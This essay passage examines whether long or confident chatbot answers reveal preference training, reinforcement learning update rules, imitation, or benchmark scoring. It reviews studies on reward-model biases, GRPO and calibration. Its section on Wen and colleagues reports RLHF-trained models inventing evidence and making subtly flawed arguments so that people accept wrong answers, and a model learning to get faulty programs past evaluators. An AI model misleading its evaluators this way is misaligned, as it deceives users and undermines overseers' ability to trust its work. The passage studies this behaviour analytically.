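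Whether preference training lengthens or shortens answers depends on the preferences. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and RLHF no longer lengthened the answers. Refusals are often both short and harmless. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports a similar case in which the chosen answers followed a short template, and ordinary DPO moved the model's outputs towards it, to about 15 words. Short answers are therefore not evidence that a developer skipped preference training. Long answers can also arise without raters, as a later section describes.

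### Counterfactual pairs

The correlation of 0.72 does not prove that the reward model scored length itself. To isolate length and other features, Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs by rewriting answers twice. For length, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to be longer, and then rewrote the long version to be shorter, each time under an instruction to change nothing else. The two rewrites form the pair. The researchers left out the original answer because rewriting leaves traces of its own, such as smoother wording, and comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effects of these traces with the effect of length.

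Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork, scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs on average. In the human judgments described earlier, people preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. The human figure is based on the 89 pairs left after removing ties and split votes, so its sampling error is roughly ten points either way. Even so, these people clearly favoured the shorter answer, the opposite of what the inference's second premise assumes.

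The gap between reward models and people varied a lot by feature:

- The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%.
- They chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, at about the same rate as people, and disagreed with the human majority on only about one pair in seven. (The paper's appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for removing list formatting should be, so it is unclear how the plain versions were written.)
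- They chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did, and disagreed with people on more than half.
- They chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on about 41% of individual pairs.

The result for flattery shows that two sets of raters can favour a feature equally often and still disagree about when it is welcome.

Some of the pairs differ in more than the feature they are meant to isolate. The example printed for length expands a ten-word sentence, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress," to 41 words. The longer version recommends "at least 30 minutes daily", mentions cortisol, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training". It has more information and much more jargon, so a person who rejected it may not have objected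 to its length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. Lists had won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer was a list, and answers with jargon had won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one contained it. The reward models evidently exaggerated the slight advantage of jargon. Their preference for longer answers is harder to explain. Length had about the same correlation with the choices in the training data as with human judgments of the rewritten pairs, where people leaned against longer answers, so a simple surplus of long winners, like the one in WebGPT, probably doesn't account for it.

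Training the reward models further on 1,000 pairs in which the losing answer had been deliberately lengthened reduced their preference for length by about 15 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of 0.7 to 29.7 points. Their disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot on either version of the reward models, so their study shows what the reward models favour but not how closely a chatbot's outputs would match those preferences.

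### Whether longer answers say more

Raters may choose longer answers because they contain more useful information. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to reward for this reason. In one of their samples, a multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before RLHF, the WebGPT model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and added a paragraph explaining why the other options fail. Any sensible rater would prefer the second answer for its content rather than its length.

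Another sample supports the opposite view. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory before RLHF. After RLHF, it wrote a long paragraph that also covered discomfort, safety, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The second answer makes many more claims, but a reader would learn little from them.

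To separate the effect of length from that of content, an investigator could write four answers to each question: a short and a long one with the same few facts, and a short and a long one with the same larger set of facts. The rater rewards length if padding an answer raises its score, and rewards content if adding facts at the same length does. A rater can reward both, and the four scores would show the size of each effect.

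Several studies carry out parts of this design. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school mathematics, where a solution can be made shorter or longer and stay correct. An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa language model, gave wordier solutions higher scores, while state-of-the-art models could overcorrect and penalise them. This is good evidence that the older model rewarded length itself. An investigator who tested a current reward model to learn about a chatbot from 2023 might therefore get the direction of the selection pressure wrong.

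For their vagueness pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for two answers of roughly equal length, one touching on many points in general terms and one explaining a single point in depth. The reward models tended to score the general answer higher. Part of what looks like a preference for long answers may therefore be a preference for answers that seem to cover more, as longer answers usually do.

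An answer can also be more informative and still be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images, and measured their bias towards informative answers separately from their bias towards long ones. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When that share was raised to 50%, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges apparently preferred the more informative answer even when it was wrong. So even if the objection is correct about why raters prefer long answers, that preference may not improve the model.

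Some of human raters' preference for longer answers seems deserved. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained models on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, with a method that estimates the length bias during training. Its estimates ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, compared with 0.99 from a calculation that treats every win for the longer answer as bias. Another correction method, R-DPO, removed 77 to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but it reversed the bias, so the resulting models preferred the shorter answer in the relevant pairs.

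### Length-controlled scores and newer models

Automatic evaluations have the same problem as reward models. In *BA-DPO*'s experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, training methods that produced longer answers always scored higher with the judge, so the higher scores might have reflected only length. AlpacaEval 2 is a widely used test in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled version is meant to correct for length by fitting a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, and reporting the win rate expected if the lengths were equal.

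By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model that Ettinger and colleagues documented scored 21.8% after SFT, 43.3% after DPO and 40.9% at the end of training. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 42.2%, 69.7% and 59.8% at the same stages. If the correction works, length alone doesn't explain the improvement from DPO, which is a better result than Singhal and colleagues got on WebGPT. However, gains from a judge's preference for lists or a warm tone would still count as improvement, and the correction may remove credit that a longer answer deserved.

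The preference data for this family of models has tended to favour longer answers, much as WebGPT's did. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), the chosen answer was the longer one in 55.25% of pairs in the data for the smallest OLMo 2 model, with a median difference of 64 characters. Preferring a stronger model's answers doesn't always favour length. When the same study paired answers from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with answers from the 1-billion-parameter one, the larger model's answer was longer in only 43.84% of pairs. In its pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families, however, the difference in length was large enough to be an easy shortcut in training.

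In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage, using 25 measures, including length. Many of the conventions that distinguish the two models were already pronounced after SFT, before any preference training, and the later stages strengthened some and weakened others. Qiu and colleagues measured how far apart the two models were, so their results don't show whether DPO made either one wordier.

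The same study compared answer lengths across 18 current chatbots. Two answers to the same prompt differed by 486 characters on average when they came from the same model and by 1,511 when they came from different ones. The gap in length between five families of open models grew by 31.5% from 2024 to 2026, even as their use of lists became more alike. The general claim that chatbots write long answers is therefore too coarse to explain with a single cause. Some developers now select against length, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they filtered the preference pairs for Olmo 3's chat version.

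Selecting against length can have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama chat model by RLHF with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before RLHF. An outsider who saw only the penalised model's brief, overconfident answers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that its developer had rewarded confidence.

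## Long reasoning in models trained without raters

Answers can also grow long when no rater has judged them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. A program gave points for correct results in mathematics, coding or logic, and for placing the reasoning and the result between the required tags. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers avoided reward models for these tasks because the model being trained can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws during large-scale training.

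The answers grew steadily longer over 10,400 training steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. This training had no raters, so an outsider who attributed the long answers to raters' preference for length would be wrong.

The released assistant, DeepSeek-R1, was partly trained with a rater. An earlier DeepSeek model judged pairs of answers, and the developers kept the chosen and rejected answers at comparable lengths. The resulting helpfulness score covered only the final summary, so it could not directly reward long reasoning, although a separate safety score covered the whole text. R1's reasoning is chatty and first-person because the developers fine-tuned it on some of R1-Zero's reasoning, rewritten in that style. People, and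 then a model, did the rewriting because users found the style more engaging.

### Longer thinking as a way to solve problems

DeepSeek's explanation is that the model solved more problems when it reasoned for longer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the report, attributes the growth to "intrinsic adaptation". With longer reasoning, the model could check its work and try other approaches. Length would then resemble leg length in the earlier example from biology, because it wasn't rewarded itself but helped the model solve problems, which was rewarded.

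At step 8,200 of training, the developers raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. Before the change, an answer that hit the limit would have ended without a result and earned no points for correctness. The jump suggests that some problems needed more tokens than the old limit allowed, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier growth in length was useful.

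Other signs of better reasoning are weaker. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its solutions before any reinforcement learning. They also drew 100 answers to each of a set of questions on which R1-Zero sometimes re-examined its work. On nearly half of these questions, the answers that included re-examination were no more accurate than the others. More checking is therefore poor evidence of better answers, though checking may still be useful, since a model may re-examine its work mostly when it is already struggling with the question. Guo and colleagues concede that R1 still overthinks some simple questions.

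### How the update rule can favour length

Liu and colleagues proposed that some of the growth came from the training algorithm. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question. In R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and the program scored them. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, with right answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

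The usual form of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer then comes to 0.01 per token if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also reinforces short right answers more than long ones.

Spreading a fixed penalty over an answer's tokens creates a selection pressure on length, even though the division isn't part of any reward. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so an update that applies the full penalty to every token acts on the whole answer in proportion to its score. Dividing the penalty by length has the same effect as giving the 1,000-token answer a tenth of the 100-token answer's penalty. If a model has made an early mistake that it won't correct, then without the division it gets the same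 penalty whether it stops at once or rambles on. With the division, rambling on reduces the penalty, so training gradually makes rambling more common.

It is uncertain whether R1-Zero's training used the division by length. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't contain it, but the code may differ from the formula. Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source implementations they inspected of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula also lacks it. They speculate that programmers carried it over from base-model training, where it does no harm because every stretch of text has the same length. If so, many developers have selected for length without knowing it.

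The training algorithm can also discourage long answers. PPO usually applies the KL penalty to each token as part of the reward, so a longer answer receives a larger total penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may keep answers from growing. GRPO instead applies the penalty outside the reward.

### Training without the division

To test their account, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. One run used ordinary GRPO, and the other used Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that omits the division by length.

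At first, answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, the GRPO answers kept growing, while the corrected method limited answer length. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model from the corrected run was about as accurate as the GRPO model, but its wrong answers were much shorter. The late growth under GRPO brought little extra reward, so it is hard to explain by usefulness. It is equally hard to attribute the early growth in the corrected run to the division, since that run did not use it.

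A second experiment used a small Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining. Accuracy and length again rose together under GRPO, and the correction again curbed the growth in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO run could easily have concluded that the model was learning to reason at greater length.

Dr. GRPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, so the two runs differ in two ways, which weakens the comparison. The standard deviation is 0.24 when one answer in 16 is right and 0.5 when eight are, so dividing by it roughly doubles the weight of the harder question relative to the easier one. Hard questions tend to have long answers, so removing this extra weight might also affect length.

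*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that answers get longer mainly because GRPO combines giving every token in an answer the same credit with dividing by length. The division seems to matter more, because Dr. GRPO also gives every token the same credit, and its answers did not keep growing in the same way.

### The balance of right and wrong answers

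If the division favours long wrong answers and short right ones, its effect on average length should depend on how many answers are wrong. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that low accuracy therefore lengthens answers and high accuracy shortens them. They add that the effect is modest in GRPO because right and wrong answers usually contribute about equally to an update.

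The arithmetic of the advantages supports this qualification. In the example above, four right answers at +1.73 balance 12 wrong ones at −0.58, and the two sides balance in any other mixture of right and wrong answers. If right and wrong answers vary in length to the same degree, the two pressures on average length therefore roughly cancel, even when most answers are wrong. They need not cancel if the wrong answers vary more, as they might when some run to the length limit. This could explain why the first group found a clear effect in a method where the second expects a small one.

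Removing one kind of answer from the update destroys the balance. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, did this with two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They calculated the advantages as usual, but updated the model on only the right answers, only the wrong answers, or both. They then measured how many points each model lost on two mathematics competitions when they cut its answers off at 8,192 tokens. A model that writes longer answers should usually lose more points.

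| Points lost under the 8,192-token limit | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.6 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 12.9 |
| Updated on both | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Updated on wrong answers only | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Updated on right answers only | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The order is the same in every column and matches what the division predicts. However, some of the gaps are tiny, and the points lost measure length only indirectly. Mu and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that right answers help a model fit its training conditions, which included the same limit. That limit may also explain why even the models updated on wrong answers lost far fewer points than the originals. An answer cut off before its result would have counted as wrong, so the reward itself favoured finishing in time.

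Discarding the wrong answers would remove the pressure towards length, but it would also lower accuracy. When the larger model learned from right answers only, its accuracy on AIME 2024 without the 8,192-token limit fell from 55.3% to 49.2%, whereas it stayed at about 55% when the model learned from wrong answers only.

The division had a larger effect, in the opposite direction, in a related method, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO). Both GRPO and GSPO use clipping, which ignores parts of an update that would change the model too much at once. GRPO clips single tokens, while GSPO clips whole answers and, with commonly used settings, discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and the division favours the short ones among them. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same image-and-text model with each method and kept everything else the same.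 Its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

They then cancelled the division in GSPO by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length. With this correction, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3,940 tokens per answer instead of 2,611 and scored 14.7% on AIME 2024 instead of 11.8%. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 11,014 tokens instead of 6,757 and scored 83.6% instead of 76.7%. The division had been suppressing length that apparently helped, although in the earlier GRPO experiments it had made answers longer without improving them. Dividing by length can therefore make answers too long or too short, depending on the rest of the algorithm.

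The choice of problems also affects answer length. Under GSPO, the image-and-text model's answers got shorter when it trained on one collection of problems, and longer when the researchers added a harder one. They attribute the growth to the reward, since harder problems need more reasoning. But the harder problems presumably also produced more wrong answers, which by their own argument would lengthen answers through the division.

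### Separating the reward from the update rule

The cleanest comparison is between two runs with the same base model, questions, rewards and length limit, where only one run divides by length. Any lasting difference in length between them comes from the division. Growth in the run without it needs another explanation, most likely that longer answers earned more reward. The Dr. GRPO experiment comes close to this design, and a third run that restored only the division by the standard deviation would complete it. An investigator could test whether the remaining length is useful by capping answers at various lengths and seeing where accuracy starts to fall.

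The inversion described earlier would not separate the two causes, because it yields a reward no matter what caused the change. It also requires a single reference model, but R1-Zero's developers replaced theirs with the current model every 400 steps.

For R1-Zero, the lengths of right and wrong answers can partly substitute for a second run. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to R1-Zero and its base model. Right answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while wrong answers averaged 1,039 and 8,206, so both grew about eightfold. The division by itself should have shortened the right answers. Harder problems that only R1-Zero could solve must explain some of their growth, but they can't explain most of it, since even the base model's wrong answers averaged only about 1,000 characters.

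Right answers grew longer, and accuracy jumped when the length limit doubled. Together, these make it likely that the reward for correct results caused much of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers. However, a habit of writing at length could have spread from wrong answers to right ones, because a model often can't distinguish the two as it writes. The update rule may also have added length, whether or not that length earned any reward.

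## Confident answers

An investigator can compare how sure a model is with how often it is right, as well as with how sure human writers sound. For length, human text is often the only baseline. But people use the word "confidence" for three different things.

A model's confidence in an answer can refer to the probability it assigns to the answer, the certainty it states when a user asks for a rating, such as "9 out of 10", or its tone, which can be assertive without mentioning certainty. These can differ for the same answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Sydney" a probability of 40%, rate its certainty at 9 out of 10, and write "The capital is, of course, Sydney." Users usually notice only the tone, so the inference from outputs to training usually starts there, but most of the careful measurements are of the probability.

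### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) calculate it in *Know When You're Wrong* by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

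Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It is 50% confident in the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by ten points in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.10.

The model in this example is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but calibration error doesn't distinguish between the two. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore also reports calibration bias, which is accuracy minus average confidence. Here it is 0.72 − 0.74 = −0.02, a slight overconfidence overall. Calibration error can also fall while confidence stays the same. For example, it would drop to 0.04 if the model learned six more of the answers in the first group.

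### Probabilities before and after each stage

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known comparison. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the model's calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. The comparison covers everything OpenAI did after training the base model, so it can't separate the effect of raters' choices from the effect of example answers. Many people nevertheless took it as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident.

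*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the training stages of one family of models built on Mistral-7B. The base model and the SFT version were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly worse. The paper attributes the difference to the first two stages' use of a "proper" loss, which a model minimises by matching the true frequencies.

Suppose that two answers to a question are equally probable at first and that 70% of the training data favours answer A. If the data are example answers, the SFT loss is lowest when A has a probability of 70%. If they are comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when β times the change in the log odds of A equals log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of about 4,800, and its probability rises to 99.98%. Fully optimised training would thus greatly magnify a mild preference among raters, as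 with the slight preference for length in WebGPT, even though nobody in this example preferred a confident answer. High probabilities could therefore be evidence of preference training without being evidence that raters liked confidence.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on 22,267 trivia questions at each stage of its training. They counted the answers to which the model gave an average per-token probability of at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

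| Stage | Right, at 0.95 or more | Wrong, at 0.95 or more | Share of these answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checked answers | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues stress that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. Much of that rise came from the model giving high probabilities to more answers, both right and wrong. By the end, there were about 4.2 times as many high-probability answers, and the share of them that were wrong had grown by a factor of 3.3, to 13%. That share does not prove overconfidence by itself, because a three-token answer that averages 0.95 per token has a total probability of only 0.86.

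Of the 789 extra confident errors, SFT added 195, the preference stage added 363, and the final stage added 231, so more than half came from stages without preference comparisons. Further DPO can raise the count, but perhaps slowly. When Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral model on 3,000 preference pairs, one pass raised its confident errors only from 7.25% to 7.32% of questions, and eight passes raised them to 10.82%.

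The exact figures may be unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. They give 38, 23 and 63 confident errors for the same Llama base model, and they conflict on whether chat models answered more or fewer questions correctly than their base models did.

The format of the prompt also had a large effect. A Llama 3 base model made 18 confident errors, while its chat version made 637 with the usual chat markup and 108 without it. About 85% of the increase depended on the markup. The share was 66% for a Qwen model and 49% for a Mistral one. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but among these three models that is true only of Mistral, where about 51% of the increase remained without the markup. As printed, the base models' prompt also included two worked examples, which the chat models' plain prompt lacked.

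Xie and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of methods by training one chat model, Qwen3-4B, separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same questions from seven benchmarks, without raters. On open-ended questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 with SFT, 0.117 with DPO and 0.135 with GRPO.

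According to the paper's abstract, DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. However, calibration error fell under both, mainly because accuracy rose. DPO slightly reduced how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (from 0.806 to 0.785, where 0.5 is chance), and GRPO barely changed it. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what these methods do to a well-calibrated model. It does show that imitation can repair calibration, so a good calibration score is weak evidence that a developer skipped preference training.

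Models from the same developer can also differ widely in how often their confident answers are right. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time when it gave a similar probability.

### Whether raters prefer confidence

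The evidence on raters mostly concerns tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked five models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. These included one to write in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" manner and another to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who could use Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

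| Tone requested | Answers in which crowdworkers saw a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers got more assertive, crowdworkers saw fewer errors and the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% in their results could be partly chance. The gap between their results and the crowdworkers' is much harder to explain by chance, though the researchers knew what they were testing, which may have biased them.

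Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with quality scores from a separate group of crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction, since good answers may simply sound assured. Their design resembles counterfactual pairs but is less strict, because the instructions changed content as well as tone. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused 24% of requests under the cautious instruction, compared with 3.5% normally, and the table excludes those refusals.

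Two other studies offer similar evidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the preference datasets that developers use for training and found that people were biased against answers expressing uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Rewarding length could therefore make answers seem more confident to readers, even if the wording is no more certain.

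Hosking and colleagues also looked for the effect of training. At a given quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. They call this result preliminary, and it is very weak evidence about the effect of RLHF because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Reward models and stated certainty

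*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested experimentally whether reward models favour stated certainty. The researchers took pairs of answers from a public test of reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to each answer. Reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward with a high confidence score (7 to 10) than with a low one (0 to 3), even when that answer was labelled in the test as the worse of its pair. Only the confidence score differed between the two versions, so it caused the difference in reward.

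Leng and colleagues trained models with RLHF and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. They report that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. When the Llama model answered directly, its calibration error fell on four of six test sets. For the Mistral model, it rose on five of six, by less than 0.02 each time.

Two further runs explain more. In ordinary RLHF, none of the training prompts had asked for a rating, so the reward model's bias had few ratings to act on. Leng and colleagues added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, and in a last run they also retrained the reward model to prefer low ratings on bad answers. These are the calibration errors for the Llama model on four of the test sets:

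| | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| RLHF with requests for ratings | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| The same, with the corrected reward model | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |

A model that always claimed complete certainty would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. For the model in the third row, those shares were 0.096, 0.225, 0.559 and 0.499, almost exactly its calibration errors. It must have claimed near-total certainty about nearly everything, even on exams where it got about half the questions wrong. The last two rows differ only in the reward model, so this is strong evidence that a reward model's bias can create overconfident ratings. The result also fits the earlier covariance rule, because the bias had its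 full effect only once the answers that training selected among included ratings.

Rewarding something else that raters like does not necessarily have this effect. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for sycophancy over two passes of GRPO, and the model's calibration error rose by only 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The training may have been too short to produce a larger increase.

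### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Raters' preferences could also select for answers that are more convincing in substance. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, giving them three minutes for each and paying more for correct verdicts.

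People approved the trained models' answers more often, by 6.0 points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which people accepted the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. They were often highly confident in these mistaken judgments.

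The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments with subtle flaws. The evaluators' feedback suggests that these tactics misled them more than tone did. The models could do this without assigning their answers a higher probability or stating more certainty, and Wen and colleagues measured neither. Their result supports the claim that training on raters' judgments makes wrong answers more persuasive, which is different from making models overconfident. The short time limit probably enlarged the effect, since the passages were about 5,000 tokens long.

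The study's programming task used no reward model. Wen and colleagues noticed that their evaluators checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests available. The evaluators' approval rate then rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with almost no gain in correctness, and their rate of mistaken verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model became better at getting wrong programs past people even though an automatic test did the selecting. An outsider who attributed this result to raters' choices would be wrong about the method, although the test did imitate a weakness in how people checked programs.

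### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the pressure to answer confidently comes from tests. In their account, models keep stating plausible falsehoods because most evaluations give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better policy whenever it has any chance of being right.

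A penalty for errors can reverse this. If a wrong answer loses k points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)k on average. At p = 0.2 that is 0.2 − 0.8k, which is negative once k exceeds a quarter of a point. In general, answering raises the average score only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A developer who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure should therefore deduct three points for an error.

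*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. A developer who ranks checkpoints by their scores on such benchmarks, as the makers of Olmo 3 did, will tend to keep a checkpoint that guesses over one that expresses uncertainty.

The same scoring has a more direct effect when it serves as the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that right-or-wrong rewards give a model an incentive to guess when uncertain, and that training can then put most of its probability on a single answer. Suppose a model gives three answers to a certain kind of question probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and each is right exactly that often. Answering in those proportions earns 0.345 points on average (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²), while always giving the first answer earns 0.40. With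 a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the formula given earlier puts the optimum for the first answer at 60%. The model has learned nothing new about these questions, and that answer is still right only 40% of the time, so the model's calibration is worse. Its answers also become less varied, a loss that has its own disputed history.

This argument predicts some kinds of confidence better than others. A right-or-wrong test favours answering over abstaining, and when used as a reward, it also favours concentrated probabilities. It has no obvious effect on tone, since "I'm only guessing, but Canberra" earns the same point as "Canberra, without question" if the grader accepts both. Excessively assertive wording therefore needs a different or additional explanation.

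*Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a remedy in which the model states a probability q that its answer is right, and the reward takes q into account. One suitable rule deducts the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, a model that states 20% loses 0.16 points on average, and one that states 90% loses 0.65. Honesty about uncertainty then earns a higher reward, whether or not raters like it.

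### Confident text as a model for answers

Confident wording may also come from imitation. Encyclopedias, textbooks and answer keys state most facts flatly, and people who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't reply, so their ignorance rarely appears on the web. A model that learned to write from this text would pick up the confident tone of people who mostly knew their subject, and would use it even on subjects it had learned little about.

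Falsehoods can also arise this early. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues mathematically, without reference to raters or tests, that a model that predicts text well should state some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

The base models in Huang and colleagues' study each got thousands of trivia questions wrong, and almost always gave the wrong answer a low probability. But the prompt and its two examples called for only a name, so the wrong answers expressed no doubt. Someone who saw only the text would have found the base model as assertive as the chatbot.

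SFT can extend the habit of answering confidently. If every example is written by someone who knows the answer, a model that lacks the knowledge can still learn to reply in the same form. This would explain why confident errors in the Tülu 3 family quadrupled before any preference training, even though the SFT loss rewards calibration on the training examples. The model learns to sound sure as often as the writers of those examples were, which may be more often than its own knowledge justifies.

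### Telling the three sources apart

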